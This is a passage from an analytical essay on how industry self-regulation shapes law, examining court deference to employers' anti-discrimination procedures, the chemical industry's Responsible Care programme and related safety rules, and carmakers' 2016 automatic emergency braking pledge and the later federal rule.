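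A ruling in 2000 went further. An employee alleged that her immediate supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy required her to report harassment first to that same supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. Both features conflicted with the guidelines of the federal agency that enforces discrimination laws. The court treated the guidelines as non-binding, remarked that "any reasonable policy will do", and ruled for the company.

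Deference became more common over time. In the district courts, where cases begin, judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, the researchers found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30 percent of opinions. Some of this increase may have come from more employers adopting formal procedures. More cases would then have involved one, so deference would have become more frequent even if judges had treated each procedure as before.

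Edelman and colleagues also found that judges deferred more in cases about intentional unequal treatment than in cases about hostile workplaces, even though the Supreme Court had made company procedures relevant to the latter. This suggests that judges were not simply following the Supreme Court. But the Court's decisions came in 1998 and the sample ends in 1999, so most of the hostile-workplace opinions must have come before those decisions, which weakens the comparison.

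### What deference does for employers

Employees won at least something in 43 percent of the opinions. Krieger and colleagues examined how deference was related to winning using logistic regression, which estimates how factors change the odds of an outcome. They allowed for the employee's race, sex and occupation, the type of court, the legal claims and the year, among other things.

Each structure a judge deferred to was associated with a fall of about two thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything (a coefficient of −1.10). That would lower an otherwise even chance to 25 percent. If the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate, the chance would have been about 23 percent. An unexamined structure therefore helped an employer almost as much as one a judge had examined and approved. Judges also deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

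It is less clear that deference causes employers to win. A judge who has already decided for the employer may cite its procedures afterwards to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out from written opinions, but they offer some evidence against it. The link between deference and employer wins holds when they compare opinions by the same judge, and it is stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees. It is also about as strong when an employer asks for judgment without a trial in a case about intentional unequal treatment. Judges deciding such a request must not draw inferences against the employee, so Krieger and colleagues think it unlikely that they would knowingly use a company policy to justify ruling for the employer. They think judges often infer fairness from a formal policy without noticing.

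These checks account for differences between judges better than differences between cases. An employee with little evidence may not challenge the company's procedures. The judge then has nothing to examine, the opinion counts as deferential, and the employee loses because the case was weak. Comparing opinions by the same judge doesn't remove this problem, so the estimated effect of deference is probably too large.

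On the other hand, the sample leaves out disputes that never reached a judge. If lawyers turn away employees who failed to use a grievance procedure, the procedure has protected the employer without appearing in any court opinion. Krieger and colleagues add that their argument holds whichever way the causation runs. Either way, employers can see that companies with formal procedures win, so they have reason to adopt them whether or not the procedures reduce discrimination.

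### Two kinds of influence compared

Forestalling is usually deliberate and happens before there is a rule, while legal endogeneity happens after a vague rule has passed and can be unintended.

Forestalling and legal endogeneity are both hard to detect. When forestalling succeeds, there is no statute to examine. With legal endogeneity, a statute exists but its wording need not change. Companies' influence appears only in how courts and regulators apply the statute, so comparing its text with company documents would not reveal that influence.

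Employers' grievance procedures only partly fit the definition of anticipatory compliance. Employers adopted them when the ban on discrimination was already in force, but no law required the procedures, and employers were guessing at what courts would accept. Some may have had other reasons, such as keeping staff or treating them consistently.

Both processes favour practices that many firms have adopted. Survey respondents reacted most to schemes that covered a whole industry, and judges deferred more to structures as they became more common. A firm that invents an unusual practice may gain little from either process until its rivals copy it, and by then the influence belongs to the industry as much as to that firm.

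### Symbols and expertise

Critics of deference object that it rewards firms for appearing to comply. Krieger and colleagues point out that an employer can win in court with a policy that nobody follows or a grievance procedure that employees are afraid to use. They cite Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), who found that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little to improve the position of women and minorities. If courts accept such measures anyway, employers have less reason to look for ones that work.

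Scholars more sympathetic to firms reply that companies often know best how to comply. A hospital, a school district and a power company have different workplaces, so any single grievance procedure a legislature prescribed would probably suit none of them well. A vague statute lets each employer work out its own method, and officials can learn from the results. Solomon defends a version of this view, arguing that new governance can combine the best of state regulation and self-regulation.

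This is a good reason to let firms choose their methods, but a poor reason to accept those methods unexamined. In the opinions that Krieger and colleagues studied, judges who examined structures found them inadequate almost as often as adequate (an average of 0.20 per opinion against 0.22). Judges may have looked hardest where employees had already produced evidence of a problem, so the failure rate for all structures could be much lower. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with a general presumption that employers know what works. Research on diversity programmes supports the same conclusion. Agreements with tangible hiring or promotion goals that someone would hold the employer to did increase the number of women and minority managers.

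Courts can examine how a company applies a policy without deciding whether it should have one. In a 1986 case, a power company refused to promote a woman because she was married to another employee, and defended the decision by citing its policy against nepotism. The court found that the company had not applied the policy to many men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman. It did not question whether a company may have such a policy.

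## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is a voluntary programme of safety and environmental codes that began among Canadian chemical makers and had spread to 45 countries by 2000. Its founders said openly that they hoped to avoid stricter laws. US chemical makers adopted it in 1989, and researchers have since used US pollution records to check whether members did better than other firms. Its influence on the law is a separate question, because a code can impress legislators while doing little for the environment, or the reverse.

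### From a one-page statement to a condition of membership

In the early 1980s Dow Canada compared the opinions of people living at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by their opinion of the whole chemical industry, so the company's own good conduct had little effect on their opinion of it. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces the programme to the realisation that companies like Dow could restore their image only by acting together.

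The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association had written a one-page statement of policy in 1979, but it bound nobody. A dozen members signed it in 1983. Some others held back because their lawyers feared that, after an accident, a judge might treat the statement as the standard of reasonable care. (This is the process that Edelman described in employment law, seen from the side of a firm that stood to lose by it.)

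In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people, most of them living nearby. That year the Canadian association made commitment to the statement a condition of membership. Company experts then drafted six codes of practice with 152 elements, and a panel of outside experts and environmental and labour advocates reviewed six or seven versions of each code. In 1994 the association added external verification of members' performance.

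American chemical makers started with a narrower programme. In March 1985 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Community Awareness and Emergency Response (CAER), which encouraged plant managers to tell neighbours about hazards and keep emergency plans up to date (Montgomery, 1986, *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents*). That August another Union Carbide plant, at Institute, West Virginia, leaked a toxic cloud that sent more than 130 people to hospital.

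*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. The American version had ten principles and six codes, one of them based on CAER, with more than 100 management practices in all.

These codes specified what companies had to set up but included no specific performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but at the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled anyone.

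The trade association tightened the programme slowly. *Industry Codes of Practice* (Nash 2002) reports that it introduced optional verification in 1994, in which a hired consultant led a team of industry managers and selected outsiders. The team checked whether a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. In 1996 the board set a deadline of December 1999 for putting all the codes into practice, and began reporting companies that lagged behind to one of its committees. By July 2000 about half the members had gone through verification. The association did not require third-party certification until 2002.

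Customers were also pressing for outside checks by then. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to become certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association argued that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford wanted an independent auditor.

### Why rivals police one another

King and Lenox describe the industry's good name as a "reputational commons" that any member can damage but none can protect alone. Nash suggests that chemical makers share a reputation more than drug makers do because the public hears about chemical accidents without noticing the benefits of chemicals. Most chemicals go to other manufacturers, whereas patients can feel a medicine work.

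The largest companies have the most to lose from the industry's poor reputation. A firm like DuPont makes up so much of the industry that repairing that reputation may be worth the cost even if smaller firms contribute nothing.

For the same reason, smaller firms are tempted to contribute nothing. A firm that joins and spends little still benefits from the better reputation, as long as outsiders can't tell it apart from the firms that made an effort. Membership can even make this harder to do, and King and Lenox compare it to a smoke screen. They note that after an accident, a member could cite its membership as proof of having taken care.

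A trade association is in a weak position to prevent this because it depends on members' fees, and antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another. A company that thinks the association demands too much can leave and still benefit from much of its lobbying.

American chemical distributors were stricter. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and many distributors grew tired of a different audit from each supplier. Their association launched its own code in 1991 and later made third-party verification compulsory. It ended the membership of three companies in 1995, and of nine more that refused on-site audits after 1998. Nash attributes this to commercial pressure. A distributor with poor practices could lose its suppliers, which would hurt it more directly than damage to the industry's reputation.

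### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, the public register of factory emissions, for 1987 to 1996. Their sample contained 3,606 plants from about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its industry branch, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

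Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than expected for their size and branch of the industry, and to work in branches that polluted more. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, as one would expect of firms protecting their reputations.

Members improved more slowly than non-members with similar starting emissions, size and other characteristics. The gap was small but statistically significant, at 0.045 points a year on the relative score, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes.

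A comparison like this can mislead because members chose to join. Firms that found pollution hard to cut may have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Firms that were going to cut pollution anyway may have joined to get the credit, which would make it look better.

To address this, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time (a fixed-effects model), which removes any difference between firms that stays constant. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. The estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so the test could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

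King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. They suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more, perhaps by turning critics' attention to them. But the comparison uses only three years of data from before the programme, when the register was new.

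Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt differently with the problem that owners choose whether to join. They looked for what economists call instruments, which here are facts that affect whether a plant's owner joins but have no direct effect on pollution at that plant.

Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Meeting the programme's codes then costs Dow less, so the whole company is more likely to take part, including a plant in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. The Louisiana plant is a fairer test because it is in the programme for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. This method works only for companies with several plants, so for the full sample the researchers relied on whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and on how common participation was in the plant's branch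 of the industry.

Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme, and its pollution intensity, which adjusts for output, by 15.1 percent. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so participation offset between three and four years of that decline. Member plants may still have become cleaner, but by less than they otherwise would have.

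The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another with the same owner. This assumption is doubtful where a company's engineers work across several sites. But such a spillover would make the programme look more effective than it was, so it can't explain an increase in pollution. Earlier membership of the association is a less convincing instrument, since long-standing members may have differed from other firms in ways that affected their later pollution. An earlier draft of the study, which covered fewer plants, mostly found no difference between participants and non-participants. The evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

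Both studies end before certification became compulsory. The programme grew out of a catastrophic accident, but the studies measure routine emissions, so they can't show whether accidents became rarer. Nash pointed out that King and Lenox looked only at toxic releases and so missed the areas where the programme seems to have changed firms most. Researchers who conducted interviews at 16 medium-sized firms found that nearly all had involved employees more in community relations, and that all 16 now audited the safety of their carriers.

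The Canadian record looks better but is harder to interpret. Members cut total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while output grew. Moffet and colleagues attribute part of the cut to government reporting rules and legal limits. The association also covered more than 90 percent of Canadian capacity, which left few non-members to compare them with.

### The emergency planning law of 1986

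Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, the year after CAER began. The act required each state to set up an emergency response commission and local planning committees (Congressional Research Service, 2009). Plants had to tell these bodies which hazardous chemicals they held and help them plan. CAER was already encouraging plants to work with their communities on emergency plans, so the timing and the resemblance are both consistent with CAER having influenced the act.

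The wording of the act suggests a different source. Section 302 adopts a list of extremely hazardous substances that the EPA had published in November 1985. That list, of about 400 chemicals, was part of a voluntary EPA programme for local communities. Congress therefore copied this detail from the regulator, not from industry. Federal officials had also published a guide to planning for hazardous materials in 1981, before CAER existed. CAER may have helped in practice, since Ohio used it alongside federal guidance to prepare a statewide strategy, but the statute shows little sign of it.

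The act's public information provisions went much further than CAER. Companies had often claimed that their chemicals' identities were trade secrets. According to Montgomery, the negotiators in Congress let them withhold a chemical's identity from the public, but not from officials, emergency crews or doctors, and not from anyone after an accidental release. The negotiators also left in place the right-to-know laws that about 23 states had by then.

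The act, which is still in force in 2026, also created the Toxic Release Inventory. The Senate's bill would have covered only plants that made or processed more than 200,000 pounds of a chemical a year, but the final threshold fell in stages to 25,000. The inventory is probably the act's most influential part. It was not modelled on CAER, and it later provided the evidence against Responsible Care.

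### Process safety: from recommended practice to federal rule

Industry practice had a clearer effect on the process safety rule that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, issued in February 1992. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants that handle dangerous chemicals.

In *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992), OSHA names several industry documents that preceded its rule. The chemical makers' association had produced a report on managing process safety, and Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, had sent OSHA recommended practices. In 1990 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published Recommended Practice 750 on managing process hazards. OSHA proposed its rule in July of that year.

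The rule resembles these documents in its approach. It requires firms to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, train workers, maintain equipment, control changes to a process and investigate incidents. Like the Responsible Care codes, it prescribes a management system and sets no limit on releases. A witness from Oryx Energy told OSHA that the proposed rule and Recommended Practice 750 were similar. *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules*, a 1990 article in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, reported that many plants already followed many of the proposed practices, which would now have the force of federal law. The rule's reading list, reproduced by J. J. Keller, includes the oil industry's document and the chemical makers' guide.

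Industry also took ideas from the government. After the leak at Institute, OSHA ran special inspections and, in its report on them, called for "performance-oriented standards" covering the overall management of chemical production. Organization Resources Counselors quoted that report to OSHA when recommending a management approach. New Jersey, Delaware and California had their own accident-prevention laws, and the European Community had its Seveso Directive. OSHA would probably have written some rule without the industry's guides, though perhaps with more detailed requirements for equipment.

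Large companies supported the rule. Arco Chemical, where an accident had killed 17 people in July 1990, strongly endorsed it. Firms objected mainly to particular burdens. Several opposed having to notify OSHA of their sites, and OSHA dropped the idea because companies already reported similar information under other laws. The American Petroleum Institute and Amoco thought OSHA had underestimated the cost, and OSHA raised its estimate from $638 million a year to $863.5 million for each of the first five years. Companies also asked for time to adapt, but OSHA phased in only two parts of the rule.

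The White House budget office raised more basic objections. It wanted OSHA to consider letting the rule expire after five years, and warned that high costs for small employers could harm competition. Most of those who commented on small plants opposed exempting them. They argued, correctly, that the danger depends on the quantity of chemicals, not the size of the firm. Covering small plants would also have suited large companies that already had such systems, so raising rivals' costs may have been part of the motive.

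In November 1990, four months after OSHA proposed its process-safety rule, Congress ordered it to issue one and listed 14 elements the rule had to contain, which left OSHA little freedom to weaken it. Most of the elements matched OSHA's draft. One required employers to consult workers on hazard assessments, and OSHA added a separate section on employee participation that the draft did not have.

The rule is still in the *Code of Federal Regulations* in 2026. The Louisiana Law Blog's *Up-to-date Process Safety Information* reports that in 1996 the EPA adopted most of it, with minor changes, for its own programme to protect the public from chemical accidents. The industry's general method, which companies once chose whether to follow, has therefore been binding for more than thirty years.

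### Site security: a rule that industry wanted to keep

The chemical makers' association added a security code to Responsible Care in 2002, after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security set up a federal programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The industry's code came first and could have influenced the federal programme, but the attacks would have led any competent official to consider fences, access and background checks. Without a distinctive detail that appeared first in the industry's code, we can only guess that the code influenced the programme.

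*Chemical Security* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the federal programme. High-risk sites had to meet 18 performance standards, write a security plan and accept inspections. By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities. Like the process-safety rule, it let each site choose its own measures, but its inspectors could order corrections if a site did not follow its approved plan.

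The legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios reported in *So long CFATS for now* (2023). Chemical manufacturers and distributors have supported reinstating the programme, according to 3E, a trade publication.

Companies had a practical reason to want the rule back: under the programme, the government checked about 500,000 people with access to sensitive areas against its terrorist watchlist, which companies can't consult themselves. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the responsible agency find a way to offer such checks voluntarily, but the agency did not agree. The programme had not resumed by then, and each site's owner was again deciding what security it needed. The industry's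 support was not enough to keep the rule in force, whatever influence it had over the rule's content.

### Did the programme hold off harsher law?

Critics have described Responsible Care as a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite one of them, Givel, who drew on previously confidential documents from the American association. Such documents can show what the industry intended but not that it succeeded.

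Responsible Care did not stop Congress from legislating on accident prevention in the United States. Thirteen months after the association adopted the programme, Congress ordered both OSHA and the EPA to write accident rules. CAER had likewise failed to prevent the 1986 act. Both programmes followed disasters that had already put legislation on the agenda, and new accidents kept it there. An explosion at a Phillips plant in Texas killed 24 people in October 1989, the month the American programme began.

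There is little positive evidence in these cases for the weaker form of forestalling, in which the laws would have been harsher still without the programme, though it is difficult to rule out. The process-safety rule took a form that companies liked, but OSHA's own inspectors had recommended it several years earlier. Public opinion offers no support either, since the industry's reputation was still falling in the programme's first year.

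The case that Responsible Care forestalled regulation is stronger in Canada. The Canadian association began collecting and publishing its members' emissions in 1991. The federal emissions register that followed covers fewer substances than the American one and requires less information about transfers within a company. Moffet and colleagues think the industry's own reporting may have influenced this design. Association officials also say the programme made the government more willing to accept voluntary commitments instead of regulations, for example on benzene emissions.

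The Canadian programme was older than the American one, covered nearly the whole industry and had external verification earlier. The survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that a programme this broad would have more influence on policy. But Canada also makes environmental law differently from the United States, and Moffet and colleagues warn that the programme's precise effect on policy is hard to discern. In the late 1980s the industry's association and member companies also lobbied against some of the new powers the government proposed for itself in the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, and critics complained that Responsible Care had made this lobbying more effective.

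Canadian courts may have given the programme another kind of legal force. A company charged with an environmental offence can often defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, and judges assess this partly by what is normal in the industry. Moffet and colleagues report that many people expected courts to eventually hold chemical companies to a standard like Responsible Care, as the reluctant signatories' lawyers had feared in 1983. In 1996, however, an Alberta court approved a settlement with Prospec Chemicals, which was applying to join the association. It required the company to get certified to ISO 14001, not to Responsible Care.

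## Car safety: from the first federal standards to automatic emergency braking

OSHA chose to draw on the chemical industry's guides when it wrote its process-safety rule, but Congress ordered the first federal regulator of car safety to start from existing standards. Fifty years later, carmakers publicly pledged to fit automatic emergency braking before any rule required it.

### The first federal standards

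The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law on 9 September 1966 and required the first federal standards by 31 January 1967. Officials had to base them on "existing safety standards" and issue new and revised standards within another year.

Some of the existing standards came from the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional body whose committees included many engineers from car companies. The federal standard for vehicle lights still refers to the society's documents. Other existing standards were requirements the federal government had set for the cars it bought. A letter from a federal official, Carter's *FMVSS Interpretation* (1972), traces one paragraph of Standard 201, which concerns people thrown against the inside of a car, to Federal Standard 515/3a. The government had published that purchasing standard in July 1966, less than two months before the act passed.

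An "existing" standard could therefore be very new, and the government itself could have written it. Congress's instruction allowed for more than the industry's own practices, although a purchasing standard can't require much that no carmaker can supply.

Congress meant this starting point to last about a year. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) explains why it was hard to move beyond it. The early standards mostly specified the design of particular components. The regulator, which became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wanted to set performance goals instead and let companies work out how to meet them. Companies sued, and NHTSA lost six of the ten cases about its rules decided in its first decade, including major ones on automatic restraints and antilock brakes. Judges wanted evidence from real driving that a technology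 was practical, which NHTSA could hardly supply for equipment that few cars had.

That demand favoured technology already on the road. NHTSA later reported that no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986. When it returned to writing rules around the turn of the century, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already fitting. Its 2007 standard for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, set a level that 98 percent of the systems in use already met.

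Early practice shaped the content of that rule, but Mashaw and Harfst doubt that rules of this kind changed much, since carmakers might have fitted the equipment to nearly every car anyway. They also think that waiting for the industry can lead to deaths. In their account, the prospect of a federal mandate kept airbag development going when hardly any buyers wanted airbags, and thousands of people died in the years before airbags became common.

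### The pledge of 2016

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash. A full system warns the driver, brakes if the driver does nothing, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently (dynamic brake support).

NHTSA had studied the technology for several years, and in 2011 it added the warning function to its New Car Assessment Program, which rates new cars out of five stars. In September 2015 ten carmakers committed to making warnings and automatic braking standard. The next month NHTSA agreed to begin work on a rule for heavy trucks, so a rule for cars must have looked possible. By March 2016 twenty carmakers had made the commitment, and together they held more than 99 percent of the American market.

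NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, brokered the pledge. Each company promised that at least 95 percent of its vehicles with a weight rating of up to 8,500 pounds would have automatic emergency braking in the production year beginning in September 2022. From September 2025 the promise covered vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, adding large vans and heavy pickups.

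The brakes had to pass a modest test, and carmakers vouched for their own results. According to IIHS (2016), the brakes had to slow the vehicle by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slows from 25 to 15 mph still hits the obstacle, though with only 36 percent of the kinetic energy. Even so, the institute estimated that systems at this level would cut rear-end crashes by 40 percent.

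These requirements came from existing safety ratings, not from the carmakers. The braking threshold was the one for an "advanced" rating in the institute's tests, and the warnings had to meet some of the criteria in NHTSA's star ratings. Carmakers may still have influenced which thresholds the pledge used, because they and their trade associations attended the meetings that settled the details. Consumer groups did not attend those meetings but had a separate one in January 2016.

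### The case for a binding rule

That same month three consumer groups petitioned NHTSA to require all three functions, including dynamic brake support, on every light vehicle. When the pledge came out in March, the Center for Auto Safety, one of the three groups, called it "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive" in *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal* (2016). The pledge was expensive because it let companies keep selling the brakes as a costly option for several more years.

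Consumer Watchdog (2016) gave the full argument in a letter that the leaders of the other groups also signed. The pledge left out one vehicle in twenty, gave cars with manual gearboxes two more years and omitted dynamic brake support. Its test required far less than some companies' systems could already do. Honda had systems that could stop a car from 40 mph before it hit a stationary vehicle, and the European rating programme called for a stop from about 43 mph. Consumer Watchdog feared that such a low target would keep the technology from improving for a decade.

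The letter also objected to the pledge on enforcement and procedure. If a car fails a federal standard, its maker must recall it, whereas a company that broke the pledge would face no penalty. A rule would also have required NHTSA to justify its choice of test and estimate how many lives the rule would save. The letter cited an estimate from NHTSA research that automatic braking alone would save about 40 lives a year.

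Consumer Watchdog also accused NHTSA of negotiating with carmakers behind closed doors to avert a rule. The dates only partly support this accusation. The first ten companies had signed up four months before the petition, but talks continued after it arrived. NHTSA also kept minutes of the meetings and put them in a public file.

The groups sued NHTSA for not answering their petition, and in January 2017 the agency denied it. The denial, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017), relies heavily on the pledge. NHTSA expected the pledge, its own star ratings and private ratings to bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, and sooner. It saw no market failure and wanted to give other rules priority. But it promised to monitor carmakers' progress and left itself free to start writing a rule later.

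Some of the critics' fears proved wrong. All twenty companies kept the pledge even though they faced no legal penalty for breaking it, and many now sell systems far better than it required. But the critics were right that it would leave large differences between cars. In 2025, Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* said that many systems still did not work reliably at higher speeds or protect pedestrians at night.

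### How much time the pledge saved

NHTSA said the pledge would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a rule could, since it thought 2025 was the earliest realistic date for a requirement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that the earlier start would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

Consumer Watchdog objected that carmakers had more than six years to meet even the first target, while the Secretary of Transportation, Anthony Foxx, had recently said that making a rule takes three to four. The two figures are not comparable, because Foxx's estimate covered only writing the rule, and carmakers would have needed more time to redesign their vehicles.

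The rule that followed is a better comparison. Congress ordered it in November 2021, and NHTSA set a deadline of September 2029, seven years and ten months later. At that pace, a rule begun when the consumer groups petitioned in January 2016 would have taken effect in late 2023, about a year after the start of the pledge's first target year. If the deadline moves to 2031, as NHTSA now proposes, the same calculation gives late 2025, close to NHTSA's original estimate.

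But the eventual rule is much more demanding than the pledge. A rule that only copied the pledge's test would have needed less research and less time for carmakers to adapt. So a three-year gain is possible, but probably near the top of the plausible range.

### A much harder rule

The infrastructure law of November 2021 required NHTSA to mandate collision warnings and automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles and to set minimum standards for their performance. Congress left the content of the tests to NHTSA, which proposed a rule in 2023 and issued it in the spring of 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127.

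The pledge and the rule have little in common beyond the technology:

| | Pledge of 2016 | Rule of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles covered | At least 95 percent of each company's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | All new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid any contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid any contact in tests, in daylight and darkness |
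| Speeds at which the brakes must work | No general requirement | Up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead, 45 mph for pedestrians |
| Braking for no reason | No test | Two tests |
| Consequence of failure | None in law | Recall |

The system must apply the brakes at speeds up to 90 mph when a crash is imminent, but it has to prevent the crash only in the track tests, which go up to 62 mph. In some of these tests, the driver is already braking, which is the situation dynamic brake support is designed for.

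NHTSA (2024) acknowledged that the rule would force companies to improve their technology. Congress had wanted regulation to do this in 1966, but NHTSA had largely stopped attempting it after its defeats in court. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

### Petitions, a lawsuit and a later deadline

Carmakers objected mainly to the ban on any contact. In June 2024 their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. The petitioners asked the agency to permit contact at up to about 6 mph and to tolerate some failed runs, for example by passing a vehicle that succeeded in five of seven. They also wanted drivers to have a switch for turning the system off.

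The practical dispute was over what existing cars could do. In NHTSA's 2023 research, only one car avoided hitting a vehicle ahead at every test speed and in every scenario, and the Alliance pointed out that even this car failed some runs under the hardest conditions. NHTSA replied that the car cost less than the market average and that nobody had designed it to meet the new rule, so other companies should be able to match it by 2029. This is a good argument that the performance is achievable, but a weaker argument that cars can achieve it reliably enough to meet a rule that allows no failed runs.

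The Alliance also cited the 2016 pledge, arguing that NHTSA's tests could not support the rule because automakers had designed the tested vehicles only to meet that pledge. That explains why so many fell short, but it does not show that the rule was impractical. If a car built for a much easier target came close to passing, cars designed for the harder one should do better.

In November 2024 NHTSA rejected the main requests from the technology's early adopters and did not make the test easier. It made some technical corrections, clarifying its requirements for the warning light and sound and fixing a pedestrian test that was harder than intended for very narrow vehicles.

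On 17 January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule. In its announcement, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it said that it supported the technology and cited the pledge as proof. It preferred the European standard, which allows a system to reduce the severity of a crash instead of avoiding it. It also complained that NHTSA had worked with carmakers in 2016 but had since rejected their advice.

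A new administration took office three days later. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the government asked the court in February 2025 to pause the case while it reviewed the rule. The Alliance did not object, and the court agreed. In March 2026 the government told the court it was preparing to give carmakers two more years.

A proposal issued on 24 November 2026 would move the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA explained that cars from the 2025 model year still had trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

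Safety campaigners disagreed. Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, called the delay unnecessary because 90 percent of new cars already had some form of automatic braking. But many of those systems could not pass the new tests. Chase's stronger argument was that the delay was inconsistent with the same department's effort to speed up the arrival of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

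The proposal keeps the 62 mph tests and the ban on contact. But NHTSA asked for comments on whether the core requirements are practical and whether unexpected braking could cause accidents, so it could still weaken the tests. The lawsuit has not been decided.

### What the pledge won

On 2 December 2026, IIHS announced that carmakers had met the pledge in full. Stellantis, which makes Ram pickups, was the last to do so. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the company fitted automatic emergency braking to every vehicle between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds that it built in the year to August 2026.

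The pledge probably sped up adoption, but it was not the only cause. Companies also wanted good safety ratings, and Toyota was already planning to have automatic braking on 25 of its 30 models by 2017. The Consumer Federation of America complained in *Automatic Emergency Braking, A Technological Vaccine* (2017) that early progress mainly benefited people who bought luxury cars.

Heavy pickups and vans provide the best evidence that the pledge mattered. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, an earlier progress report, shows that Ford had equipped 62 percent of its vehicles in this class, Fiat Chrysler (now part of Stellantis) 11 percent, Nissan 9 percent, and General Motors and Mercedes-Benz none. By 2026 Stellantis, Nissan and Mercedes-Benz had all reached 100 percent. The pledge did not strictly require this, because a company could leave many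 of its heavy vehicles unequipped and still reach 95 percent across its whole range. Companies had also known since 2021 that the federal rule was coming, which may explain part of the increase.

The pledge may also have delayed a binding rule. NHTSA cited it when refusing the consumer groups' petition in January 2017, and nearly five years passed before Congress overrode that decision. But work on a rule for cars might well have stalled even if NHTSA had granted the petition. NHTSA granted a similar petition for heavy trucks in 2015, with no such pledge in place, but did not propose a truck rule until 2023. A new administration that wanted fewer regulations also took office two days after NHTSA signed the refusal.

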